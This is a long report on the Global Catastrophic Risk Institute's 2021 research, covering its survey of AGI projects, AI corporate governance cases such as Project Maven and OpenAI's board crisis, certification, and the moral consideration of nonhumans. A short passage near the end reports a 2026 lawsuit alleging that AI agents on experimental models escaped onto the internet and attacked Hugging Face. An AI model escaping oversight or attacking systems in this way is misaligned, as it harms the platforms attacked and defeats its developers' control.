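# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2021: AI corporate governance, the ethics of nonhumans, and plans for 2022

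## GCRI in 2021: people, money and research program

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small, nonpartisan think tank in the United States that studies dangers to human civilization, including nuclear war, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Baum was still its executive director in 2021. Legally, GCRI is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a public charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, so donations are tax-deductible. It has no central office. Its founders designed it for remote work, so the COVID-19 pandemic had only a limited effect on its operations.

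GCRI uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of an event that would severely harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. The definition appears in CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, the notice of a talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Baum (2015) tried to clarify the term on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. He explained that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what some other writers call existential risk. When COVID-19 had already killed more than a million people, GCRI (2020) called the pandemic a global catastrophe only "by some definitions".

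GCRI divides its work into four areas: research, outreach, community support and organization development. In outreach, its staff share their findings with policymakers, standards bodies and companies. Community support means advising newcomers to the field and introducing them to others in it. Organization development covers hiring, administration and recruiting collaborators.

The main record of what GCRI did in 2021 is its *2021 Annual Report* (2021), which Baum wrote and GCRI first published as "Summary of 2021-2022 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising". Baum closes with an appeal for donations, and he chose what to count as an accomplishment. His judgments of how good a year it was therefore need more caution than his lists of papers, talks and hires, which a reader can check.

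### Staff and money

*Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates* (Baum 2018) reports that GCRI had about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000 in 2018. The annual budget grew to approximately $300,000 by the end of 2020 and $400,000 by the end of 2021.

GCRI spent the extra money mostly on people. McKenna Fitzgerald had joined in 2020 as project manager and research assistant, and in 2021 GCRI promoted her to deputy director after a year in which she managed its largest advising program so far. It also hired Andrea Owe, an ethicist, as a full-time research associate in 2021. Owe had been an intern in 2018, working on the ethics of outer space, and had done contract work on AI ethics in 2020. Robert de Neufville, a political scientist who had worked with GCRI since 2013 and had been its director of communications since 2016, left in December 2021. Baum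 decided to see what the organization needed before hiring anyone else. The permanent staff therefore ended the year the same size, and much of the team growth Baum describes was among outside collaborators.

GCRI's reserves at the end of 2020 would have lasted until the beginning of 2022, and those at the end of 2021 until the beginning of 2023. The reserves had grown in dollars but still covered only about twelve months, which is a short time for an organization that wants to offer researchers permanent jobs.

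GCRI's most notable funders were Gordon Irlam, a philanthropist with his own charitable foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donors' money to work on humanity's long-term survival. Irlam paid for AI projects at GCRI in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and GCRI announced that he gave another $200,000 for AI work in 2022. That was half of its annual budget at the time, and at an organization this small, one donor's interests can set the research agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, which cites five of the fund's grant rounds.

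### The turn to AI

Of the seven publications that GCRI reported for 2020, three were about AI. The others covered asteroid defense and its connection to violent conflict, the difficulty of putting a probability on existential catastrophe, and, in two magazine essays, the failure to prepare for the pandemic. All nine publications that GCRI listed for 2021 were about AI. Baum explains that research had "concentrated heavily on AI, thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam."

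Irlam's money cannot be the whole explanation, since he had also funded AI work in the previous two years, when GCRI still published on asteroids and pandemics. GCRI had also announced in 2020 that it would do substantial work on AI. But Baum acknowledges that the details of the year's work depended on which projects were funded, and the topics that dropped off the list were those without an earmarked donation. Some work on other subjects continued but did not appear on the list. Owe gave talks on the ethics of space exploration, and outside collaborators were preparing research on various topics for the Society for Risk Analysis.

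Three of the nine publications concern the governance of AI companies, including the use of certification, and three more, all by Owe and Baum, concern the moral standing of nonhumans and the natural environment in AI ethics. The other three are a survey of projects that aim at general AI, a review of collective action, and a paper on AI and sustainability. Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre led the sustainability paper with a Princeton University group that studies systemic risk. It covers AI in sectors such as agriculture, where networks of sensors feed data to software that sets how much water and fertilizer to use. This can reduce harm to the environment, but it can also fail on a large scale if the training data do not match local conditions, if a few corporations come to control most environmental analysis, or if an attacker disables many farms' systems at once.

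Baum describes GCRI's productivity as higher than in earlier years, and its publications did increase, from seven in 2020 to nine in 2021. Six of the nine appeared in journals, compared with five of the seven in 2020. The 2021 total also includes a forum post and a self-published technical report dated 2020. In 2018, GCRI produced six research papers with about a third as much money. Paper counts exclude the advising and policy work that the larger budget also supported, but they did not rise in proportion to income.

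In its plans for 2021, published a year earlier, GCRI said it would continue its policy outreach and try to turn public concern about the pandemic into a broader effort on catastrophic risk. It would run its advising program at least once more and study AI ethics and governance, as well as how to quantify and compare risks and make decisions under extreme uncertainty. It also intended to grow cautiously, by working with more part-time collaborators and hiring one or more of the best full time.

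Baum concluded that the work had been largely consistent with these plans, and he took this as a reason for confidence in the plans for 2022. The staffing record supports him, since Owe moved from contractor to employee just as the plan described. The advising program ran again and the policy outreach continued. The research record supports him less, because no publication on the 2021 list is mainly about quantifying risks or comparing different ones. None of the eight talks on Baum's list is about the pandemic, either. GCRI had also worded the plans broadly and made them conditional on funding, so keeping to them is weak evidence that it can predict what it will do in a given year.

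### Counting the projects that aim at AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do well across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that can beat the world champion but do almost nothing else is narrow AI. Earlier surveys of AGI research had compared technical designs. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) covered who was trying to build AGI, where, and for what purpose. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search. Irlam's foundation paid for the new survey, and Irlam and others commented on drafts.

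The reason for counting teams comes from the theory of races. If several teams compete to build AGI first, each has an incentive to save time on safety, although all of them would be better off if none did. In a game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Fitzgerald and colleagues cite, the danger rises with the number of teams. It also rises when each team strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and when the teams are so close in ability that skipping a little safety work could decide the winner. A survey can provide some evidence about each of these conditions.

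Fitzgerald and colleagues worked only from public material, most of which they gathered between June and September 2020. They went through three years of the field's main journal and conference proceedings and ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, neither of which Baum had used in 2017. They sorted every project by seven attributes: type of institution, openness of its code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. They counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown any public sign of activity since the start of 2018, so a team that disbanded in 2019 still appears.

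Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects, compared with 45 in the first survey. To separate real change from better searching, they used what they now knew to work out which projects had existed in 2017. Most of the increase came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 24 had already existed in 2017 and Baum had missed them. With the old search methods, the team would have found only 13 new projects, for a total of 46.

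| | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| State a humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| State an intellectual goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Publish source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
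| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

The institutional rows add up to more than the total because a few projects were counted under two types of institution. OpenAI, for instance, counts as both a private corporation and a nonprofit.

The two right-hand columns show modest changes between 2017 and 2020. Academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mainly because their leaders retired or moved to other work. Private corporate projects rose from 32 to 39, perhaps because AGI research had begun to make money in the short term, or perhaps only because interest in all kinds of AI was growing. In the annual report, Baum describes "a shift in trends" toward smaller, more corporate and less open projects. He is describing the difference between the two surveys, which a reader could easily mistake for a change in the field. Fitzgerald and colleagues say explicitly that the field had changed little.

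Forty-five of the 72 projects belonged to corporations, 39 of them private and six publicly traded. Only three projects stated profit as a goal, but the survey counted only explicit public statements, and it notes that many more presumably seek profit. Eighteen projects had dedicated safety work, twelve acknowledged the issue without working on it, and four dismissed it. The survey found no position on safety for the other 38, which could mean they neglected it or just didn't discuss it publicly. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. The survey found no sign of a military pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, though it would not have detected a secret program.

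They were fairly hopeful about cooperation. Thirty-two projects were based in the United States and five in China, and six projects operated in both countries. Many teams shared staff or parent organizations, and DeepMind, the London company that Google owns, was working with OpenAI on safety research. The authors thought this looked more like a community than a race, although the newly discovered projects had fewer such ties.

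The most consequential choice Fitzgerald and colleagues made in the survey was to exclude work on deep learning, the training of large layered neural networks on data, unless a project explicitly aimed at AGI. There was too much of this work to examine project by project, and experts disagreed on whether it could lead to AGI. The survey therefore counts DeepMind and OpenAI but not Google Brain, Google's other large AI group. They acknowledged that the picture would be substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning, which went on to produce the general-purpose language models of the following years. Of the four projects the survey ranks as large, only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build leading models of that kind. The other two were academic brain-simulation efforts in Lausanne. The survey's list of contenders was soon out of date, but its observation that corporations dominated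 the field held up much better. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from this observation that the governance of AI companies needed urgent attention.

### Many hands or one

De Neufville's last major paper for GCRI takes up the race problem in more general terms. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, define collective action as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. How hard it is depends partly on whether self-interest and the common interest coincide. Developers who settle on a shared technical platform all gain from it, whereas a developer in a race may gain by neglecting safety, to everyone else's detriment. The difficulty also depends on how many must act, which de Neufville's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the main structural factors.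 Some problems can be solved by a single effort, such as a mission that deflects an asteroid for the whole planet. Others, such as greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the total of everyone's efforts. AI presents both kinds of problem: one laboratory might invent a safety technique that all the others are glad to copy, but a laboratory's own restraint can't stop its rivals from cutting corners. De Neufville and Baum review government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the community concerned, and expect none of them to be enough alone. They recommend a mix, at different scales, and add that much will depend on how open developers are about their technology.

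## How AI companies can be governed in the public interest

GCRI's 2020 survey showed that corporations ran most AGI projects. In July 2021, Baum and two co-authors from outside GCRI, Peter Cihon and Jonas Schuett, published *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum 2021), a study of who can influence those corporations and how. Cihon was an independent consultant who later joined GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and Schuett worked at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. As far as the three knew, their study was the first survey of the subject.

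They use "corporate governance" broadly to mean the ways people manage, operate, regulate and finance corporations, so the term covers the work of regulators as well as chief executives. They define an actor as a person or group that can affect how a company governs its AI. Future generations are not actors because they can't act now. But they will live with the results, and their interests are part of the public interest.

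The authors leave "the public interest" mostly undefined. They reject only the view that a corporation's sole aim should be to maximize profit for its shareholders, and they acknowledge that not everyone in the field agrees with them. This makes the survey useful to people with different values, but readers can't use it to determine whether a particular change was an improvement. For example, someone who wants the US military to have the best available AI would consider the survey's main success story a failure.

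"Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest" divides the life of an AI system into four phases to work out where each actor can intervene. In the first, research and design, developers choose a task, a type of model and the data. In the second, they test the system. The third is putting it into production, which includes checking that it complies with the law and deciding who is responsible for it. In the fourth, the company operates the system and monitors its effects. An initiative that changes none of these phases has no effect on any AI system. Researchers inside a company have the most freedom in the early phases, while journalists and the public mostly see the later ones.

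| Actor | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Set policies, review processes, oversight bodies and company culture | Published principles may change nothing in practice |
| Workers | Shape designs directly; press managers through letters, leaks, walkouts and unions | Managers control their jobs |
| Investors | Raise concerns, vote on proposals, replace directors, sell shares, sue | Most proposals are non-binding, and replacing a board is costly and rare |
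| Partners and competitors | Set contract or insurance terms; set an example; compete on ethics | The largest AI companies can usually dictate terms to partners |
| Industry consortia | Pool experience and write standards | They may lobby for the industry at the public's expense |
| Nonprofits | Do research, campaign, build coalitions | Money is short, and some comes from AI companies |
| The public | Choose products, protest, vote | The issues are complex and switching products is a nuisance |
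| The media | Investigate, explain, publish leaks | Investigative budgets are shrinking, and early research gets little coverage |
| Governments | Pass binding rules, tax, subsidize, buy, inform, support soft law | Enforcement is often weak |

Soft law consists of nonbinding rules that people expect to have some indirect legal effect. For example, a court may find that a company met its legal duty by following its industry's standard. That gives companies a reason to follow the standard, but it can weaken the law if the industry writes a lax one.

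Even binding settlements may achieve little. In 2011 Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over alleged violations of its own privacy policy, and the violations continued. The company settled again in 2019 for $5 billion, and made a profit of nearly $18.5 billion that year.

### Project Maven and the other cases

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense project that used AI to classify the contents of drone video. In 2018 someone leaked Google's part in it to the technology site Gizmodo. Gizmodo did not name its sources, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum think they were probably Google employees. The report let other employees discuss the project without having to expose it themselves. More than 3,000 of them signed an open letter against it, and other news outlets covered the protest. Google's leaders at first stood firm, and several employees resigned (Nolan 2026, *Employee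 revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then announced that it would leave the project and publish principles to guide its future defense work.

The leak led to press coverage, and the letter turned employees' unease into a specific demand. The employees also had bargaining power because AI engineers were scarce. The authors expected this power to fade if the supply of engineers grew faster than demand. The same sequence of leak, press coverage and letter preceded Google's decision to end Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that more than 1,000 employees had opposed.

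Similar letters failed at other companies. Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for a military cloud computing contract, but it didn't. Hundreds of Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and about 6,000 asked it to stop using AI for oil extraction. Amazon refused both requests at the time. The oil letter had about twice as many signatures as the Maven letter, so the number of signatures alone doesn't explain success. Both letters that stopped a project were written at Google, so their success may have had more to do with Google in 2018 than with employee letters in general.

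Shareholders had no more success. In 2019 some of Amazon's investors proposed that it stop selling its facial recognition service to government agencies, and in 2020 they asked for an independent study of the service. Amazon tried to block a nonbinding vote until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, intervened. Both proposals failed. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, investors proposed that the board set up a committee on risks to society. That proposal failed partly because the founders, who held most of the votes without owning most of the shares, did not support it. Facebook had a similar voting structure.

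Amazon changed its policy on facial recognition in 2020. Researchers had already shown that such software had racial and gender biases, and the American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned against Amazon's sales without success. Then Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM announced that it would stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Amazon and Microsoft soon followed. Microsoft's president acknowledged the other companies' decisions, which suggests that competitors influence one another, but the protests put pressure on all three at once. The earlier research and campaigning may also have contributed, though it is hard to say how much.

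In the third main case, the company acted voluntarily. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it was worried about misuse, and it reviewed the effects of each release before deciding on the next. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and nonprofits, then held discussions about how to publish risky research and advised the software company Salesforce on releasing a model of its own. The case shows how a cautious practice can spread between companies when their managers already want to be cautious.

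Cihon, Schuett and Baum acknowledge that they chose their cases partly for convenience and focused on large companies in the United States and Europe. They also did not measure or rank the levers. Their evidence can show that a lever sometimes works, but not how often it works or which one a funder with limited money should support. They treat management as perhaps the most important actor, which fits the cases, since most other actors succeeded only by changing managers' minds.

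The published paper's argument that corporations matter also includes a factual error, the claim that corporate researchers in the United States published over 50% more AI papers than academics in 2018. In fact, academics published substantially more, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021) stated when it corrected its own summary on October 28. The mistake weakens the case that corporations dominate research in general, but it does less damage to the paper's main argument, which rests on the companies' control of the largest AI products and some of the largest AGI projects.

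### Certification

Baum, Cihon and Schuett also worked with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp of the Hertie School in Berlin on certification as a governance tool. A certificate is a statement to outsiders that a system, organization or person has met a set standard. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues 2021) explains that outsiders need certificates because they can't easily check for themselves. Bias may show only after a system has been used many times, and outsiders may never see how carefully a company tested the system. A trustworthy certificate gives careful companies credit for work that customers could not otherwise see.

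Certification can fail because a company gets a false certificate without changing its practice, or because the standard is badly chosen. For instance, a rule that demands better performance might push developers to use more computing power and so more energy. Independent and repeated assessment helps with false certificates, but badly chosen standards are harder to fix because writing better ones requires understanding the problem well.

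Cihon and colleagues examined seven certification programs and proposals. They rated self-certification as easy to introduce but prone to false claims. They thought independent certification of whole organizations would be more accurate, since auditors already have experience of it. They rated the accuracy of independent certification of AI systems as high in their summary table but medium in their text. All the ratings are their own judgments, and they had little experience to go on. The schemes from the European Commission and Australia's chief scientist were proposals, and those from the engineering association IEEE and a group of Danish organizations were still in development. Malta's scheme had opened in 2020 but had received no applications, and a two-day course for executives at Queen's University in Canada had not yet run. Only Finland's free online course, *Elements of AI*, was widely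 used. More than 500,000 people had signed up, but it was an introduction for citizens rather than a professional qualification.

The better evidence on certification comes from outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices and that companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a new kind of software. Cihon and colleagues recommend that certifiers emphasize what will stay relevant as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and update the technical criteria regularly. They doubt that certification would be much use for an AI system more capable than humans, because people might be unable to correct the faults it revealed. Certification would have to happen during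 development.

### The case for long-term corporate governance

In a November 2021 forum post for the effective altruism community, Baum and Schuett argued that corporate governance that could affect the long-term future is important, that people concerned with long-term AI have neglected it, and that those people could do something useful about it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarized the post on its site.

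The argument that AI corporate governance is important has held up best. Baum and Schuett expected that if a single AGI system came to dominate the world, it would probably come from a corporation. They also noted that tensions over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft may have led some OpenAI employees to leave and found Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the leading AI developers.

Baum and Schuett's evidence of neglect is weaker. They searched the EA Forum for "corporate governance" with "AI" and got six results, three of them about their own work, while "public policy" with "AI" returned 45. They also found no grants focused on corporate governance in the AI program of Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the field. But a keyword search can miss relevant posts that use other terms, and they knew of at least one that theirs had missed. Their definition is also a problem, because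 if corporate governance includes government regulation, some of the 45 posts on public policy were about corporate governance too, and the gap was smaller than 45 to six. They acknowledged that the two topics overlap. It would have been more accurate to claim that people had neglected what happens inside companies.

They proposed building expertise, developing ideas and working out which ideas deserved priority. Researchers can do these things, but companies might not change as a result. The July survey deliberately did not measure whether they would.

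### OpenAI's board and the power of its staff

One of the survey's few examples of a successful oversight body was the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, which had persuaded the company not to sell facial recognition to the police. Later events showed that the board had influence only when the company chose to listen. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones with tasers in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023).

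OpenAI had gone further and given a nonprofit board legal control of its business and capped investors' profits. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, which had offered them all jobs. Within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had fired him left.

A chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), offers an explanation of the crisis at OpenAI. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of public companies to abandon their social aims under pressure from the stock market. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, but it paid its employees partly in equity and gave Microsoft a stake in its profits. The chapter calls groups like employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders"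 because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter presents this account as speculation, and employees may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had acted badly.

The crisis at OpenAI differed in two ways from what the 2021 survey described. In the staff letters that Cihon, Schuett and Baum discuss, employees pressed managers for restraint. OpenAI's employees had the same leverage, that they would be hard to replace, but used it against directors whose duty was to put the mission before profit. Cihon, Schuett and Baum also expected the largest AI companies to dictate terms to their partners, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers.

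Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard see the opposite danger at OpenAI and Anthropic, because self-appointed guardians decide how much of investors' profit to give up for the mission. They argue in a paper, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, that the only earlier company to try this was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians harmed investors and set back their own cause. Critics thus disagree on whether such guardians are too weak or too unaccountable, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 mainly supports the view that they are too weak.

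When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's government had more success than the nonprofit board. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that the state investigated for a year and a half and obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Elon Musk, an early donor, had sued over the company's move away from its original structure, but *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost.

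Critics doubt that the state obtained enough. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website, points out that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine have to judge whether their own decisions as company directors serve the nonprofit's mission.

### Google returns to military work

After Project Maven, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. By April 2026 it was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified work. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal that same afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in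 Classified Military Work* (2026).

The contract permits "any lawful purpose". It says the technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this language does not bind the Pentagon. The letter grew to around a thousand signatures but did not change the decision. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes appealing to senior managers and drafting limits for government contracts, but Google never evaluated the limits. In October another engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

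*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* predicted in 2021 that workers would lose influence as the supply of AI graduates grew or demand for them fell. Workers at Google did lose influence, though for somewhat different reasons. A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs and companies' hope that AI would replace engineers. She added that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organize. The 2021 paper had already noted early signs of this, including new moderators for internal forums and an end to regular meetings where staff could question executives.

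In 2020, each company that gave up sales to police made it easier for the next to do so. Competitors' influence had also reversed by 2026, when Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies in its agreements on classified networks.

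### Do companies change only when states compel them?

A common objection to work on corporate governance is that companies accept costly safety rules only when a powerful state makes them a condition of doing business or threatens fines and prison, not when activists ask. Baum and his co-authors can reply that they count regulation as part of corporate governance. That answers the objection by definition, but leaves open whether reformers should spend their time on companies or on legislators.

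Google's weapons pledge supports the objection. The pledge was more than a gesture, since it lasted almost seven years without any law behind it, but nothing stopped Google from dropping it. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, likewise stresses that outside regulation remains important and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

The objection assumes that states will use their power to promote caution, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic for setting limits on its own technology. The company had refused to accept the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic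 asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October.

California has sued OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on the company's experimental models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The suit came after the attack, which a rule about testing might have prevented.

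That same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They called for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and addressed the letter to the US government rather than their own managers.

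## The case for counting nonhumans in AI ethics

GCRI worked on corporate governance to get AI companies to serve the public, including people not yet born. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Owe and Baum (2021) asked whether animals, ecosystems and AI systems also deserve moral consideration. They found that most work in AI ethics ignored nonhumans, and argued that this was a mistake.

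Giving something moral consideration means actively valuing it for its own sake, or intrinsically. A farmer who looks after her bees only because they pollinate her apple trees gives them no moral consideration, however well she treats them. Owe (2021), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that people can fail to give nonhumans moral consideration either by denying that they have intrinsic value or by neglecting to recognize it. The definition fits many ethical theories, including those based on the results of actions and those based on strict duties.

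The argument uses two concepts from environmental ethics, which GCRI calls ontological and ethical anthropocentrism. Ontological anthropocentrism is the view that humans are separate from the rest of nature. Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans have value for their own sake. A person can hold either view without the other. A biologist may regard humans as one species of ape and still think that only humans matter. A religious believer may think that God set humans apart and also told them to care for animals for the animals' sake.

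### What the survey counted

Owe and Baum looked for attention to nonhumans in four sources, including 84 sets of AI ethics principles that Anna Jobin and colleagues had compiled and the list of projects in Baum's first AGI survey.

| Material | Number examined | No attention to nonhumans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 | 90% |
| AGI projects | 45 | 40 | 89% |
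| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 | 86% |
| Chapters of the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 | 76% |

The two books gave dedicated attention to whether AI systems could have moral status, but not to any other nonhumans, such as animals or ecosystems.

Counts like these depend on how the reader interprets vague wording. *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper by Owe and Baum from the same year, gives examples. They had gone back to the 84 sets of principles to see what those that mentioned sustainability valued. The phrase "societal and environmental well-being" appears both in guidelines by a European Commission expert group and in a document from IEEE. Owe and Baum decided that the Commission's experts valued nonhumans for their own sake, partly because they also mentioned "other living beings", but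 that the IEEE document valued only humans, because the rest of the passage was mostly about human well-being. Both decisions are reasonable, but another reader could have made either one differently.

Some of the numbers also contain errors or unexplained differences. Owe and Baum found 11 sets of principles that mentioned sustainability, but when they grouped these sets by what each one valued, the groups added up to 13. Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, reported attention to nonhumans in 8 of 34 book chapters, whereas the original counts come to 10 of 61. These discrepancies are too small to change the general picture.

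The survey shows that people in AI ethics seldom wrote about nonhumans, not that they thought nonhumans were worthless. A committee that writes rules for hiring software has little reason to mention wetlands, and an AGI project may publish only a sentence or two about its goals. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) believe that the focus on humans is mainly an oversight, and they report that others in the field generally welcomed their contributions.

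### The argument and what it leaves open

The argument starts from the biological fact that humans are animals and part of nature, so ontological anthropocentrism is false if taken literally. Facts about ancestry don't by themselves establish what has value, but this one removes one reason for treating humans as a separate case.

Owe and Baum then point out that the things people value in humans also occur in other beings. Many animals feel pleasure and pain, form preferences and can have lives worth living. This is hard to deny for a dog or a pig, but much harder to establish for a forest, which has no experiences as far as anyone knows, or for a computer program. An opponent could instead base moral status on a quality that other animals lack, as Immanuel Kant did with rational autonomy. But newborn babies also lack rational autonomy, and almost everyone thinks they matter.

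The remaining premise is that it would be an unfair bias to value something in humans but not elsewhere. If a child's pain is bad because of how it feels, then a piglet's pain is also bad if it feels the same. Partiality toward one's own species, like parents' partiality toward their own children, can justify giving humans more weight, but good parents still think the suffering of other people's children matters. Owe and Baum allow giving humans more weight, noting, for example, that a human can have a longer and richer life than a spider.

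The appeal to fairness does not cover biodiversity, because biodiversity is a feature of whole groups of living things and not something we already value in individual humans. Owe and Baum rely on separate arguments for the intrinsic value of things like biodiversity. They don't need every argument to succeed, since one good argument about one kind of animal is enough to refute ethical anthropocentrism. The argument about animals that can suffer seems good enough.

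However, Owe and Baum take no position on which nonhumans count or how to balance their interests against those of humans, and in the sustainability paper they say they disagree with each other about which ones have intrinsic value. An AI developer would often need answers to these questions. For instance, one project that Microsoft supported analyzes geographic data to plan mosquito control that reduces dengue fever with as little environmental harm as possible. Someone who cares about ecosystems may approve of this, while someone who gives weight to each insect may not. Both give nonhumans moral consideration, so the paper's argument can't be used to decide between them.

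GCRI returned to the question in a 2022 survey of theories about the intrinsic value of nonhumans. GCRI concluded that people who want to value nonhumans have many theories to choose from, but noted that philosophers had written less about artificial ecosystems and artificial life. It was also surprised at how little research there was on diversity and beauty as sources of intrinsic value.

### Five recommendations

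Owe and Baum recommend five changes:

1. AI ethicists should study nonhumans in depth, including how to balance their interests against ours and whether AI systems are biased against them.
2. People who write AI principles should explicitly recognize the intrinsic value of nonhumans.
3. Organizations should include projects that help nonhumans among those they consider.
4. Developers should take account of unintended harm, such as the effects of energy use, and should not use a system that would do too much of it.
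5. Researchers should find out how to build the interests of nonhumans into the design of AI systems.

Microsoft's AI for Earth program already did some of the work called for in the third recommendation. For example, it supported Wild Me, which uses image analysis to monitor endangered species.

The research on bias would extend established work on how AI systems tend to reproduce prejudices in the data they learn from. Baum and Owe give the example of the word "nature", which people often use only for things humans have not affected, as if humans were not part of nature. A system that learned from such text might pick up the same assumption. Baum and Owe suspected this but had no measurements of the bias in any AI system, and they said that nobody had studied it.

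For the second recommendation, Owe and Baum cite the Montréal Declaration, which requires AI to permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. As an example of a stronger principle, they suggest making the flourishing of "all sentient life and the natural environment" the main objective of AI. That goes further than their argument supports, since one can accept that animals matter for their own sake without thinking that a tax program's main objective should be to help them.

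The design of AI systems matters most if an AGI ever becomes powerful enough to dominate the world. Owe warns that even a very well-designed AGI could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if it were built to advance only human interests. An AGI that inferred what people want from their behavior would see billions of them buying meat, and might expand factory farming as efficiently as it could. The animals' suffering would count against this only to the extent that people's behavior showed they cared about it.

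Baum and Owe acknowledge that there is no ready alternative. Methods that infer values from human behavior may not work for nonhumans, and they can't work for people who do not exist yet, because no one can observe their behavior. Baum had earlier discussed using proxies to represent both groups, but someone would still have to choose the proxies and decide how much influence to give them. Baum and Owe say more work is needed to see how such a scheme could operate in a real system.

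### Sustaining and optimizing

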